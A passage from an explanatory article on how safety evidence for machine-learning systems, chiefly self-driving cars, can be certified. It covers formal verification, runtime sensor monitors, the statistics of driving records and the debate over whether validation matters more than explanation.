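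Neural networks are much harder to verify. Vidal and Ferry explain that many of these problems are NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. They are fairly optimistic because one important family of solvers has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. But even for Le and Cao's small digit-reading networks, the program found proofs for only about half the images at one setting. The developer would also have to rerun the proofs for every new version.

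Some properties are also hard to state mathematically. Proving that a car brakes for any person would require a mathematical definition of what people look like to a camera. Stability under small changes to the pixels has a precise definition, but a network can be provably stable and still wrong, for instance if it always mistakes the same cyclist for a signpost.

### Monitoring the product in use

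A runtime monitor checks for problems while the product is in use. In the car with two sensors, it could raise an alarm whenever the lidar and radar readings differ too much. The monitor uses only the sensor readings, so it works the same way whichever good model is in the car.

The developer has to choose how large a difference should trigger the alarm. The difference between the two readings normally has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the readings follow a normal distribution and arrive independently ten times a second, a threshold of four standard deviations produces about two false alarms an hour, and a threshold of five produces about one every two days. If the lidar gets stuck at its average value, the threshold of five still catches the fault on about 48 percent of readings. But successive readings on a real road are not independent. If a car follows a lorry at exactly the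 average distance for ten minutes, the stuck lidar could go undetected the whole time.

After detecting a fault, a system must also respond safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, stresses that no single response is safe in every situation. For example, a robot that stops suddenly while carrying a load may drop it. The survey also warns that backup components may share software, calibration or a power supply, and so fail together. An alarm in the lidar-only car is useful only if something else can bring the car safely to the side of the road.

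Another reason to monitor a product after certification is that, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, an initially well-supported claim can lapse when the product's hardware, software or use changes. A monitor can show that the product has left the conditions the safety case assumed, but a person who has to step in also needs enough time, information and authority.

### How many miles without a death?

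The most direct evidence of safety is a long record without serious failures. Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a fatal crash. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, a record this good must have had at most a 5 percent chance of happening at a rate of p. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives

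n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need five and a half years to cover it.

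One death does not necessarily mean that a car is more dangerous than a human driver, but it raises the number of miles needed to show otherwise:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The test is also hard for safe cars to pass. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and even a car with a tenth of the human rate would have only a 74 percent chance. Manufacturers can learn faster by measuring more common events. If they measure injuries that happen 100 times as often as deaths, they need only a hundredth of the miles, but they then have to argue that a car that causes few injuries will also cause few deaths.

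A driving record does not depend on any explanation of the model, and it covers faults nobody has imagined, if they occur often enough. But it applies only to the model that drove those miles. If the manufacturer installs a retrained network halfway through, adding the two records together assumes that the versions are equally safe, which their similar test scores do not show.

The total can also hide dangerous conditions. If 1 percent of the 275 million miles were driven in snow, that is 2.75 million miles. With no deaths, those miles show only that the death rate in snow is below 109 per 100 million miles, or 100 times the human average. A manufacturer would need stronger evidence to start selling the car in a snowy country such as Norway.

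### Should validation come before explanation?

Some researchers conclude that regulators should worry less about explanations and more about whether systems work. In health care, Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 for putting validation first. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) make a broader case that also covers finance and criminal justice. They use "validation" to mean checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust before and after release, with independent bodies doing some of the checking.

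They classify systems by validity and explainability. An explainable system that is not yet valid may be useful for exploration, but they consider it unsuitable for high-stakes use. A valid but opaque system may be acceptable, and their example is a validated diagnostic tool that produces trustworthy results nobody can explain. They also argue that explanations can do harm, because people may trust bad advice more when it comes with a reason.

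The usual reply is that tests cannot cover conditions nobody has seen. D'Amour and colleagues found, using photographs of the retina, that two networks can pass the same validation and behave differently with a new camera. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel classify a system as either valid or not, but it is valid only for the conditions in which someone has checked it. The two researchers leave open how far anyone can establish validity in systems that keep changing, and insist that validation should not become an excuse for opacity where explanations are practical.

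*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to want explanations, which is that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. In the paper's example, one car speeds because it has the wrong speed limit, and another speeds because it has calculated that this is the only way to avoid a crash. The two cars might behave identically in one test, but the first needs a better map, while the second raises a question about what the law should allow.

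Still, the objection about unseen conditions also applies to most explanations. An attribution score for a daytime scene does not show what the car will do at night. An explanation fills the gap that testing leaves only if it gives a rule that correctly predicts behaviour beyond the tested cases. A short decision tree gives such a rule for the model's output, and a proof gives one for a single property, but a heat map does not give one even if it is faithful.

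The advocates of validation therefore have the better argument that it should count most in a safety case, but their opponents argue persuasively that explanations can help testers find the right tests. An explanation may give a tester a reason to remove the crossing stripes, and the test can then expose the explanation, if it is misleading, before anyone relies on it.

### Which evidence supports which claim

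| Evidence | Claim it can support | After retraining | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement true of every good model | Any good model of this class uses this input | Still holds if the new model is in the set | Good models outside the class or the search |
| Average attribution, such as DASH | This feature matters on average across training runs | Roughly holds if the data and procedure stay the same | What the certified model uses |
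| Inherently interpretable model | The model follows exactly this rule | Someone has to read the new rule | Whether the rule suits new conditions |
| Intervention or sensor-failure test | This change has this effect on this model | Repeat the test | Changes nobody tried |
| Formal verification | The property holds for every input in a stated range | Repeat the proof, unless it covers the whole set | Properties nobody can state precisely |
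| Runtime monitoring | The product detects certain faults at a known rate | Often still holds if the monitor checks only the inputs | Whether a safe response is available |
| Record of use without failures | The failure rate is below a limit in the conditions covered | Needs a new record, or an argument that the old one still applies | Rare conditions and new places |
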